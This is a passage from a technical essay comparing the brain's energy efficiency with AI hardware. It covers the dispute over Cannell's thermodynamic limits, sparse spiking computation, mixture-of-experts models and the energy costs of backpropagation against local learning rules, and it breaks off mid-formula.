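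Next, he treats a synapse as an analog multiplier. Its signal consists of many charged particles, and random variation in their number limits its precision. Eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles and 6,000 electronvolts per operation. At 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt.

Finally, he adds the energy used by the wiring. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and assumes that a signal loses at least one bit's worth of energy in every tile. Sending 10 bits a second through all the brain's wiring then takes another 0.1 to 1 watt.

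The total minimum is 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. If the brain uses 20 watts, the ratio is 10 to 100. These ratios depend heavily on the assumption that synapses have 8 bits of precision. Each extra bit requires about four times as many particles, so a 5-bit synapse would need about 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. Cannell cites measurements that average around 5 bits, but argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy.

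### The dispute over Cannell's limits

In 2023 a writer called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit and lose only the Landauer minimum. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication would then be below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

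Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and that these include both brains and GPUs. He agreed that he should have stated this qualification more consistently. The qualification makes his claim much weaker, because a limit on conventional computers depends partly on a judgment about what engineers will manage to build.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the wire model is wrong even for ordinary chips. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so today's wires lose several hundred thousand times more energy than necessary.

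Cannell took the match between his formula and real chips as evidence for the formula. Byrnes showed that charging an ordinary wire to 500 millivolts loses a similar amount of energy, so the match doesn't favor the tile model. He also rejected the idea that a signal is copied from tile to tile, because on a wire a tenth of a millimeter long, the voltage rises along the whole length practically at once.

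A coaxial cable is a more concrete counterexample. One contestant in a prize contest on Cannell's article calculated that a 100-meter cable carrying a 1-watt signal would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Cannell's lowest figure for wires was 10 femtojoules. The cable is much thicker than a wire on a chip, and Cannell's article mentions a tradeoff between a wire's thickness and its energy use. But that tradeoff is a matter of engineering, and the cable shows that his figure can't be a general minimum for electrical wires.

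Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected to Cannell's treatment of synapses. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he pointed out that each spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through membranes, and that the cell then has to pump them all back. He couldn't see how this could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to multiply precisely and also has to store and update a weight. This could explain some of the particles, but only if the brain uses the precision they provide.

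The organizer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had promised to reward entries that advanced the debate, without judging who was right. He announced four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023): Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr. Each received $150, some of it from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. After the contest he called the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about design tradeoffs sensible.

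Physicists outside the contest have also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel called it very unlikely in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), citing cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. David Wolpert presumed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that evolution had highly optimized the brain's energy use because the brain uses so much energy. These views are compatible, since evolution could only optimize what it could build from cells.

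The critics have the stronger argument about physics, but their objections mostly concern how much better future hardware could be. That mattered to Cannell because he was arguing about the speed of AI progress. Today's chips signal at around 500 millivolts and fetch their weights from separate memory, and the energy they use for this can be measured, whatever the theoretical minimum is.

### The hardware's share for different workloads

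The table below compares the machine's energy per MAC with the brain's 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic operation. The first row uses the range *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives for large-scale inference on recent NVIDIA systems, including the energy used by memory and networking. The training row uses the earlier figure of about 2 picojoules per calculation, or nearly 4 per MAC.

| Workload | Picojoules per MAC | Ratio to the brain |
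|---|---|---|
| Inference for many users of one model | 0.2 to 2 | 0.7 to 70 |
| Training a frontier model | 3.6 | 13 to 130 |
| One user, 5-bit weights, HBM3e memory traffic only | 17 | 60 to 600 |
| One user, 16-bit weights, A100 | 211 | 740 to 7,400 |

When many people share a model, the hardware accounts for at most a factor of about 70 in the efficiency gap, and may account for none of it. For a single user, it accounts for a factor of 60 to 600 if the weights are about as precise as synapses. Much of the higher range in the last row comes from using 16-bit weights, which is partly a software choice.

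Training counts as a shared workload because each reading of the weights serves many examples. Zador and colleagues put the energy for training a frontier model at 50,000 megawatt-hours, about 11,000 times what a brain alone uses in 25 years. Hardware accounts for a factor of 13 to 130 of this gap, and the number of operations accounts for the remaining factor of 90 to 900. The training run takes about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> MACs, while the brain performs only 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> synaptic operations in 25 years.

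On a logarithmic scale, the hardware therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the gap in training energy. This split assumes that each synaptic event counts as one MAC. If each event counted as ten MACs, the hardware's factor would be ten times larger and the factor for the number of operations would be ten times smaller.

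## How much is due to sparse activity?

Cannell's brain-sized network on GPUs does about 140 times as much work as the brain, because the brain's neurons fire so rarely. Software can imitate this by leaving most of an artificial network's units inactive, but that saves energy only if the chip can skip them.

### What a spike costs the brain

Cells power their work with ATP, a molecule that releases about 8 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules when broken down. During a spike, sodium ions flow into the neuron and potassium ions flow out, and pumps in the membrane then use ATP to move them back. In 2001 Attwell and Laughlin estimated how rat cortex uses energy if neurons fire four times a second. According to *Synapses*, they attributed 47% to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving neurons, 13% to keeping resting cells ready to fire, and 6% to other work at the synapse.

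Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled their analysis up to human neurons, which are larger and have more synapses. AI Impacts sets out the calculation, which divides the ATP available to the pumps by the ATP that one spike from every cortical neuron would use:

(3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> ATP per minute / 60) / (2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ATP per spike × 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons) = 0.16 spikes per second

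The brain's energy supply limits the average neuron to one spike every six seconds. A neuron firing 16 times a second uses as much energy on spikes as about 100 neurons firing at that average rate, so only about 1% could fire that fast at once. National Geographic's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* reports Lennie's own estimate that around 1% of neurons can be active at the same time.

A spike uses 2.2 billion ATP, or about 180 picojoules, and travels to several thousand synapses. An A100 uses slightly more energy than that to fetch a single 16-bit weight from main memory.

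Later research lowered estimates of the energy used per spike. Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated from the squid giant axon, which wastes more sodium than mammalian axons do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* estimates that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* uses a figure of 3.84 × 10<sup>8</sup> ATP per spike, but a revised budget in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* has 1.19 × 10<sup>8</sup>, about a third as much. If Lennie's figure were too high by the same factor, the average neuron could still fire only about once every two seconds. The revised budget also attributes just 20% of the energy to spikes and 50% to their effects on receiving neurons, so most of the energy still depends on how often neurons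 fire.

*Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* estimates that neurons across the brain fire about once a second on average. At that rate, an average neuron is silent in 99.9% of milliseconds.

Rare spikes also carry more information each. If a neuron fires with probability p in some interval, it can convey at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

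If a neuron has a 50% chance of firing in each time step, it can convey up to 1 bit per step, or 2 bits per spike. If the chance is 1%, it can convey only 0.08 bits per step, but 8 bits per spike. A brain whose neurons fire rarely can therefore send the same information with a quarter of the spikes, but it needs about 12 times as many neurons, and each of them uses energy even at rest.

### Zero activations and mixtures of experts

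Many artificial networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative total with zero. A zero adds nothing to the units it feeds, so a processor could skip the multiplications that involve it and avoid fetching the corresponding weights from memory.

A mixture-of-experts model skips much larger pieces. A layer has several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores the experts, runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds their outputs, weighted by score. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains this design and describes a model that uses it in 21 of its 28 layers, with 16 experts in each. For each token, each of these layers runs one of the 16 plus a shared expert that is always on, so the model uses 12 billion of its 76 billion weights.

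Large open-weight models use an even smaller share of their weights. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 5.5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) uses 32 billion of about 1 trillion, or 3%. These shares somewhat overstate the saving, because a conventional model of equal skill would need fewer weights in total. Low activity in the brain also requires a larger network.

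Batching reduces the benefit, because different tokens use different experts. If each token is equally likely to use any one of 16 experts, a batch of 16 tokens uses 64% of the experts on average, and a batch of 64 uses 98%. The GPU then reads nearly all the weights but uses each one for only about a sixteenth of the tokens. An A100 therefore needs a batch of 2,400 requests, instead of 150, before the arithmetic uses as much energy as fetching the weights.

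### Why scattered zeros save little on a GPU

An expert is a single block of millions of weights, so a GPU can skip the whole block. Zero activations are harder to use because their positions change from token to token, and a GPU saves work only where a whole block is zero.

Suppose a GPU processes activations in blocks of 32 and can skip a block only if all 32 are zero. If 80% of activations are zero and the zeros fall at random, the chance that a whole block is zero is 0.8<sup>32</sup>, or 0.08%, so the GPU saves almost nothing. In Cannell's machine, 99.3% of neurons would be silent at each update if they fired as rarely as the brain's. About 80% of blocks would then be empty, and skipping them would cut the GPU's work about fivefold, compared with 140-fold for hardware that could skip every silent neuron individually.

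Programmers can store all the weights that belong to one activation together, so that the GPU can skip reading them from memory when the activation is zero. But when the GPU processes requests in a batch, it can skip those weights only if the activation is zero for every request. If 80% of activations are zero and the batch has ten requests, this happens only 11% of the time. Sparse activations and batching therefore save some of the same energy.

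Chip designers have added some support for skipping zeros. Rubin skips near-zero values, which raises its advertised peak rate by 43%. Loihi 2 can skip zeros wherever they fall, and Richter and colleagues projected a 5.4-fold energy saving on it.

### A spiking network and its quantized twin

A spiking neural network sends brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of numbers. Energy comparisons with conventional networks often just compare the number of additions in the spiking network with the number of multiplications in the conventional one. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison by pairing each spiking network with a conventional network that can represent the same values.

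Each spiking unit runs for T time steps. At every step, it adds the weights of the inputs that have just spiked to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold θ, the unit spikes and subtracts θ from the total. It can spike from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible outputs. The twin has the same connections and weights but is quantized, meaning that its activations are whole numbers, stored here in log<sub>2</sub>(T + 1) bits, rounded up. For T = 5 there are six possible outputs, so the twin uses 3 bits.

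For a single unit the match is exact, provided that the input at each step is at least zero and less than θ. Whatever remains in the running total at the end is then less than θ, so the number of output spikes is:

n = ⌊(w<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + …) / θ⌋

Here m<sub>1</sub> is the number of spikes from the first input, w<sub>1</sub> is its weight, and the brackets mean rounding down. The twin can compute this in one pass.

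Let γ be the share of the twin's activations that are zero, and s the spike rate, meaning the share of time steps in which an average input spikes. For a unit with N inputs, the arithmetic uses:

- Quantized: N × (1 − γ) × energy of a MAC
- Spiking: N × T × s × energy of an addition

If a MAC uses k times as much energy as an addition, the spiking network's arithmetic uses no more energy than its twin's when:

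T × s ≤ k × (1 − γ)

This is approximate because it leaves out updating and checking the running total at every step, which matters little for units with thousands of inputs. A nonzero activation takes between one and T spikes. If one spike were always enough, the spiking network would save energy whenever a MAC used more energy than an addition. If every nonzero activation took T spikes, the network would save energy only if a MAC used at least T times as much energy as an addition.

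The result changes when the energy used to move data is included. Each spike travels as a separate message that must also carry routing information. Yan and colleagues assumed 3 picojoules per bit for these messages, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for a steady stream in which every activation has a fixed position. One addition uses only 0.054 picojoules, so sending a spike uses as much energy as about 55 additions.

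With T = 5, the spikes from one input use 5 × s × 3 = 15s picojoules on average. The twin can stream all its 3-bit activations, zeros included, for 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 picojoules each. The two energies are equal when the spike rate s is 5%. Yan and colleagues also count the arithmetic and the weight fetches, and find that the spiking network saves energy only at spike rates below 5.7%.

That threshold assumes 4-bit weights, 4,096 inputs to each unit and a twin with 80% zeros. It is hard to meet because each nonzero activation can use an average of only 1.4 spikes out of a possible five. Raising or lowering the energy of data movement by half moves the threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%. The model leaves out the energy of scheduling the spikes, so it somewhat underestimates the spiking network's energy use.

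Yan and colleagues then measured the activity of real networks and put it into the model. The twins' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

| Task | T | Spike rate | Spiking energy / quantized energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 10 classes (VGG16 network) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| Images in 10 classes (VGG16 network) | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| Images in 100 classes (VGG16 network) | 3 | 7.1% | 1.26 |
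| ImageNet photographs (RepVGG network) | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Sentiment of sentences (transformer) | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Sentiment of sentences (transformer) | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

The transformers are so active that both twins use less energy by streaming every activation. The spiking network then sends T bits for each activation, while its twin sends ⌈log<sub>2</sub>(T + 1)⌉. At T = 15 the ratio is 15/4 = 3.75, and the ratio for a spiking version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was 3.79.

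Yan and colleagues calculated that with a sparser code, in which each nonzero activation sends exactly one spike whose timing conveys the value, the spiking network would use less energy in 7 of 12 VGG16 cases. They reused the activity of the existing networks, so the calculation doesn't show that a network using this code would be as accurate. In *STEP*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted only the input images to a code of this kind, and the accuracy of one spiking transformer fell from 95.1% to 82.1%.

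### Savings that disappear with the memory counted

Shen and colleagues also modeled the energy of three versions of an image-recognition transformer with about 30 million weights:

| Version | Arithmetic (mJ) | Memory (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantized | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version of the network is 2.5 times as energy-efficient as the floating-point version, but a quantized version without spikes saves slightly more. The spiking version uses 29% less energy for arithmetic than the quantized one. The extra energy it uses for memory cancels that saving, because every unit has to store its running total at each time step.

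This reversal depends on the assumption that each running total takes 32 bits. If 8 bits were enough, the memory energy would fall to 1.4 millijoules and the spiking version would use 21% less energy overall than the quantized one. The model also leaves out the energy of fetching weights, so its energy totals are less conclusive than they seem.

Pan and colleagues report much larger savings for a language model with 7 billion weights. They divide each activation by a threshold, round it to a whole number and write that number in binary, with a spike of +1 or −1 for each nonzero digit. Each activation takes 1.13 spikes on average, and 69% of the places where a spike could occur are empty. When the model also used 8-bit weights, its average score on seven benchmarks fell only from 70.0% to 68.8%.

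At 0.03 picojoules per addition, 1.13 spikes use 0.034 picojoules, compared with 0.23 for an 8-bit MAC and 1.5 for a 16-bit one. This gives the reported savings of 85.2% over the 8-bit MAC and 97.7% over the 16-bit one. Much of the larger saving is due to the number format, since going from 16-bit to 8-bit MACs already saves 85%.

Both percentages cover only arithmetic. At the A100's rate, fetching an 8-bit weight from main memory takes about 105 picojoules, hundreds of times as much energy as an 8-bit multiply-accumulate. For a single user, the main saving would have to come from not fetching weights for the 18.4% of activations that produce no spikes, which would limit the total saving to about 18%.

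Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume idealized asynchronous chips, which have no common clock and work only when a spike arrives. Real chips would use extra energy to detect and route spikes, and might have to fetch unneeded weights that share a memory block with needed ones. On GPUs, their model uses the whole numbers instead of spikes, and it takes as long to produce its first token as it would without the spike coding.

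In *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome*, Chiang (2026) ran a much smaller spiking network on a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind used in household devices. The network is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size internal state at each time step, and includes five features of biological neurons and synapses. Classifying one heartbeat recording took about 1.85 millijoules. Chiang writes that the biological features bring "no inference-energy advantage on conventional digital hardware", because the microcontroller does the full multiplication whether or not a unit has spiked. Chiang did not compare the model with a matched network without spikes, and the measurements could not separate the energy used to run the model from the energy used by the circuit board. The reasoning still holds for a program that doesn't skip multiplications by zero. Chiang leaves open whether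 a neuromorphic processor would save energy.

### The same spikes on different hardware

Yan and colleagues kept 12 VGG16 networks the same and varied the hardware in their model, changing how much more energy it takes to send a bit as a separate message than in a steady stream.

| Energy per bit, separate message / steady stream | Networks in which spiking used less energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 12 |
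| 4 | 11 of 12 |
| 12 (their standard assumption) | 1 of 12 |
| 64 | 0 of 12 |

The networks produced the same spikes in every row. Sparsity is a property of the algorithm, but the hardware determines how much energy it saves, so the brain's 140-fold reduction in work can't be credited to the algorithm alone. The brain benefits from sparsity because a silent neuron sends nothing and requires no weights to be fetched.

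## What does backpropagation cost that local learning rules avoid?

Training a frontier model takes about 90 to 900 times as many operations as a brain performs in 25 years. Backpropagation uses some of these operations to send errors back through the network. A local learning rule can skip that step because it changes each connection using only signals available there, sometimes with one broadcast signal. Skipping it saves at most a third of the arithmetic, so any larger saving has to come from storing and moving less data.

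### One training step

In a simple network, each layer multiplies the activations of the layer below by its own weights. Backpropagation trains the network on one example in four steps:

1. In the forward pass, layer l computes its activations, h<sub>l</sub> = f(W<sub>l</sub>h<sub>l−1</sub>). Here W<sub>l</sub> is the layer's matrix of weights and f is a simple nonlinear function.
2. The processor stores the activations of every layer, because it will need them again on the way back.
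3. It compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error down one layer at a time, δ<sub>l</sub> = (W<sub>l+1</sub><sup>T</sup>δ<sub>l+1</sub>) × f′. Each number in δ<sub>l</sub> measures how much one unit affected the error, and f′ is the slope of f at that unit.
4. It changes every weight in proportion to the error above it and the activation below it, ΔW<sub>l</sub> = −ηδ<sub>l</sub>h<sub>l−1</sub><sup>T</sup>, where η sets the size of the change.

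The T in step 3 stands for the transpose, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. It is needed because a unit's share of the error is calculated from the weights that lead out of the unit, whereas the forward pass uses the weights that lead into it.

The forward pass, the transport of errors and the weight change each use every weight in one MAC, or two operations:

| Step | Operations per weight and example |
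|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 |
| Sending errors back | 2 |
| Computing weight changes | 2 |
| Total | 6 |

*CATERPILLAR* (2017), a design for a training chip, also counts three MACs per weight and example. The research group EleutherAI uses the same total for transformers, with about 2 operations per weight and token going forward and 4 going backward. Epoch AI notes that the first layer needs only 2 operations going backward, because there is no layer below it to pass an error to.

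An otherwise identical rule without error transport would take 4 operations instead of 6. Even if learning took no arithmetic, the forward pass would still take 2, so no learning rule could save more than a factor of three per example. On a logarithmic scale, that is 16 to 24% of the 90- to 900-fold difference in operations. The factor of three also partly reflects how operations are counted, since the brain's total includes only spikes arriving at synapses and not the chemistry that changes them.

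### Storing the activations

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each 4,096 units wide, and trains on 16,384 tokens at once. If it stores one vector of activations per layer and token, at 2 bytes per number, it needs:

32 × 4,096 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 4.3 gigabytes

Real transformers store several vectors per layer because each layer computes several intermediate results. With 20 vectors per layer, the total would be 86 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of main memory on an H100.

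Dividing the layers among several GPUs doesn't necessarily solve this. The first GPU starts several small batches before the errors from the earliest one come back, and it has to keep the activations for all of them. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2023), it stores as much as the whole model would produce for one small batch.

The usual remedy is activation checkpointing. The GPU keeps only some of the activations, such as the input to each layer, and discards the rest. When the errors reach a layer, the GPU runs that layer forward again to recover the discarded activations. In the example with 20 vectors per layer, it would hold 4.3 gigabytes throughout and another 2.7 for the layer being recomputed, or about 7 gigabytes instead of 86. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 operations per weight to 8, an increase of a third.

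Programmers can avoid most of that increase by recomputing only the results that take a lot of memory and little arithmetic. *Software Tune Up For The Best Performance* reproduces figures for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. In those figures, the GPUs performed about 5% more operations than the model strictly needed when it had 22 billion weights, and about 1% more when it had a trillion. A local rule that stored no activations would avoid this extra arithmetic, which is small for large models.

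### The energy used to move data

Writing data to memory and reading it back takes energy. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, cite measurements on chips made with an older process. On those chips, one access to DRAM, the usual main memory, used about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), and one access to SRAM, the on-chip memory, used about as much as 6. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, the ratios were 150 and 18.

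These ratios show when stored activations matter. Writing one activation to DRAM and reading it back uses as much energy as 400 MACs. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, that activation accounts for n MACs in each of the three computations, or 3n in total. The energy for storing it, as a share of the energy for arithmetic, is therefore 400/(3n):

| Units per layer | Energy for storage / energy for arithmetic |
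|---|---|
| 100 | 133% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 4,096 | 3% |

In a narrow network, storing activations off the chip can use more energy than the arithmetic. Storing them uses little energy in a wide network, where the main difficulty is finding enough memory to hold them.

The weights are a bigger problem for a machine that learns from one example at a time, as an animal does. According to *CATERPILLAR*, ordinary backpropagation reads each weight twice per update, once on the forward pass and once on the backward pass. If the weights are in DRAM, the two reads use as much energy as 400 MACs, while the arithmetic takes only 3. Such a machine can't spread this energy over a batch of examples. A local rule can update a layer immediately after running it, while its weights are still on the chip, so it reads them from DRAM only once, though it still has to write the new weights back. Backpropagation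 can make the same saving. *CATERPILLAR* describes a scheme called continuous propagation that reads each weight only once for both passes.

Backpropagation is a worse fit for analog chips, which compute with continuous voltages or currents. Such a chip can run the forward pass efficiently, but storing the activations requires converting them to digital form. Jaiswal and colleagues report that this conversion takes up most of the area and power in existing designs. Forward passes also have to stop while the errors travel back through every layer and the weights change.

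### Feedback alignment

A GPU can easily read the weights in transposed order, but a brain seems unable to. A synapse carries spikes in one direction, and a neuron has no known way of detecting the strengths of the synapses it feeds. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the transposed weights with a fixed matrix of random numbers, B. For a network with one hidden layer, a linear activation function and input x, the two rules for changing the lower weights are:

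- Backpropagation: ΔW<sub>0</sub> ∝ W<sup>T</sup>ex<sup>T</sup>
- Feedback alignment: ΔW<sub>0</sub> ∝ Bex<sup>T</sup>

Here e is the correct output minus the actual one, W<sub>0</sub> is the lower weight matrix and W is the upper one. At first, feedback through the random matrix B points the hidden units in a direction about 90 degrees away from the correct one. But each update adds some of B to W<sub>0</sub>, which changes the hidden activations, and learning from those activations brings W into line with the transpose of B. The angle shrinks, although it never reaches zero. The feedback is useful whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, because it then pushes the hidden units in roughly the right direction.

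Feedback alignment saves almost no arithmetic. In a deeper network the error still passes through one random matrix per layer, which takes the same 2 operations per weight. The processor still has to store the activations, and now the random matrices as well.

Local learning rules avoid having to read the weights in transposed order, but how much this helps depends on the chip. Ikemoto (2026) explains in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* that a chip with ordinary single-port memory needs either a second copy of the weights or a different access pattern for transposed reads. A crossbar, a grid of wires with a weight stored at each crossing, can send signals through the same grid in either direction, so the transpose adds almost no overhead.

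A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through its own random matrix. With 10 possible answers and 4,096 units in a layer, this takes 1/410 as much arithmetic as passing the error through a full matrix between layers, so it saves nearly all of the third of training arithmetic used to pass errors backward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would take 24 times as much arithmetic as the full matrix, unless the network first compressed the error.

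### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, use the same circuit for prediction and for learning. Their network has no separate forward and backward directions. Every connection works equally in both, and the units keep adjusting to one another until they settle into a state that minimizes an energy function. (This "energy" is a mathematical quantity that need not correspond to joules.) Training has two phases:

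1. In the free phase, the input is held fixed and the network settles. The state of the output units is its prediction.
2. In the nudged phase, a weak force, of strength β, pulls the output units toward the correct answer. The disturbance spreads back through the network, which settles into a slightly different state.

Each connection then changes according to how its two units behaved in the two phases:

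ΔW<sub>ij</sub> ∝ (1/β) × [ρ(u<sub>i</sub><sup>β</sup>)ρ(u<sub>j</sub><sup>β</sup>) − ρ(u<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>)ρ(u<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup>)]

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the state of unit i, ρ(u<sub>i</sub>) is its firing rate, and the superscripts β and 0 mark the nudged and free phases. If two units are more active together after the nudge, the connection between them grows stronger. Scellier and Bengio prove that as β approaches zero, this rule follows the gradient of the prediction error, as backpropagation does.

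The rule is local, but settling takes many operations on a digital chip. Suppose each phase takes 20 rounds of adjustment. Each round uses every weight twice, once in each direction, so the two phases take about 160 operations per weight, compared with 6 for backpropagation. Scellier and Bengio considered GPUs less practical for this reason and expected the method to suit analog circuits, which settle physically without calculating each round. The method also requires the connection from i to j to equal the one from j to i. This is hard to justify in a brain, but a resistor does it automatically because it conducts equally in both directions. Pourcel, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Equilibrium Propagation to Lagrangian systems with arbitrary boundary conditions*, cite a projection, rather than a measurement, that networks of resistors could save four orders of magnitude in energy.

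### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The first pass uses a real example, such as an image with its correct label. The second uses a false one, such as the same image with the wrong label. Each layer learns to tell them apart by itself. It adds up the squares of its activations y<sub>j</sub> to get a number called goodness, which should be high for real examples and low for false ones. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the layer's estimate of the probability that an example is real:

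p = σ(Σ y<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> − θ)

Here θ is a threshold and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the units use ReLU, raising this probability for real examples and lowering it for false ones gives the following changes to the weight from input x<sub>i</sub> to unit j:

- Real example: Δw<sub>ji</sub> = 2η(1 − p)y<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>
- False example: Δw<sub>ji</sub> = −2ηp y<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

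Everything in these formulas is available at the connection except p, which the layer can broadcast to all its units. The layer rescales its activations to a standard length before passing them to the next layer. Otherwise the next layer could determine the goodness from their length and would have nothing left to learn.

Forward-forward makes two forward passes and changes the weights after each, which takes 8 operations per weight, a third more than backpropagation. In *Forward Target Propagation*, As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues (2025) estimated that forward-forward needed 36 to 50% more multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) than backpropagation for four small networks. Their own method computes a target for the first hidden layer and sends it up through the ordinary weights, which takes about as much arithmetic as sending an error down. It needed 0.3 to 2.5% more MACs than backpropagation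 for three of the networks and 23% more for the fourth.

Later versions of forward-forward drop the false examples. Each layer instead tries to predict the correct answer from its own activations, so one pass is enough and the total falls to 4 operations. Jaiswal and colleagues counted multiplications and memory accesses for a version of this kind in a convolutional network, a type of image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, their formulas give 27 multiplications per memory access for backpropagation and 18 for forward-forward. Combining these counts with their cost ratios shows how much the saving depends on the memory:

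| Where the data are | Backpropagation (in MACs) | Forward-forward (in MACs) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 6 + 27 = 33 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 27% |
| DRAM | 200 + 27 = 227 | 200 + 18 = 218 | 4% |

Both methods make the same number of memory accesses, because this version has to store its activations to normalize them over the whole batch. The formulas also assume that the processor fetches its input again for every output channel. A chip that reused its data better would come closer to the SRAM row. Jaiswal and colleagues project much larger savings, of 10 to 100 times, for a version with activations of only 0 or 1. Nearly all of the savings come from the number format, which replaces multiplications with additions and stores 1 bit instead of 32.

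Forward-forward can save a lot of memory, at least in principle. No error comes back later, so a layer can discard its activations as soon as it has updated its weights. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) therefore describes the method's memory use as constant regardless of the number of layers. *FFR* (2026) measured memory and training time on an 8-layer image network. Two simple versions used about 27% as much memory as backpropagation and took about 70% as long per training step, close to the two-thirds expected with a single forward pass and no error transport. More elaborate versions lost some of these gains by repeating forward passes or storing feedback.

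*Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025), however, finds that forward-forward and backpropagation need similar amounts of memory. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of network. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a million weight changes to store, but only 1,000 activations per example, so discarding activations saves little memory unless the batch is large. A convolutional network applies a few weights at many positions in an image, so its activations can take up most of the memory.

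### Learning over time

Storing activations is a more serious problem when a network has loops and must learn from past events. Backpropagation through time handles such networks by treating each moment as another layer and sending errors backward through all of them. This requires a record of every unit's state at every step. For the whole brain, a record of one bit per neuron per millisecond would reach 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits in an hour, about 300 times Cannell's estimate of what all its synapses store.

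Equilibrium propagation has the same difficulty. Pourcel and colleagues explain that the most direct way to extend it to changing inputs would be to find a new steady state for each input, store all these states and go through them in reverse.

The network could instead carry the information forward using an older method called real-time recurrent learning. This method keeps a running record of how each weight has affected each unit, so the network never has to work back through earlier steps. But n fully connected units have n<sup>2</sup> weights, so the record has n<sup>3</sup> entries, and updating it takes on the order of n<sup>4</sup> operations per step. A network of 1,000 units would need about a trillion operations per step to learn, compared with about a million to run.

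Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, keep only the part of this record that each synapse can work out for itself. Their method, e-prop, writes the gradient for the synapse from neuron i to neuron j as a sum over time of two factors:

dE/dW<sub>ji</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> L<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup> e<sub>ji</sub><sup>t</sup>

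The eligibility trace e<sub>ji</sub> measures how much the synapse has recently influenced neuron j. For a simple spiking neuron, it takes two steps to compute:

- z̄<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> = αz̄<sub>i</sub><sup>t−1</sup> + z<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>
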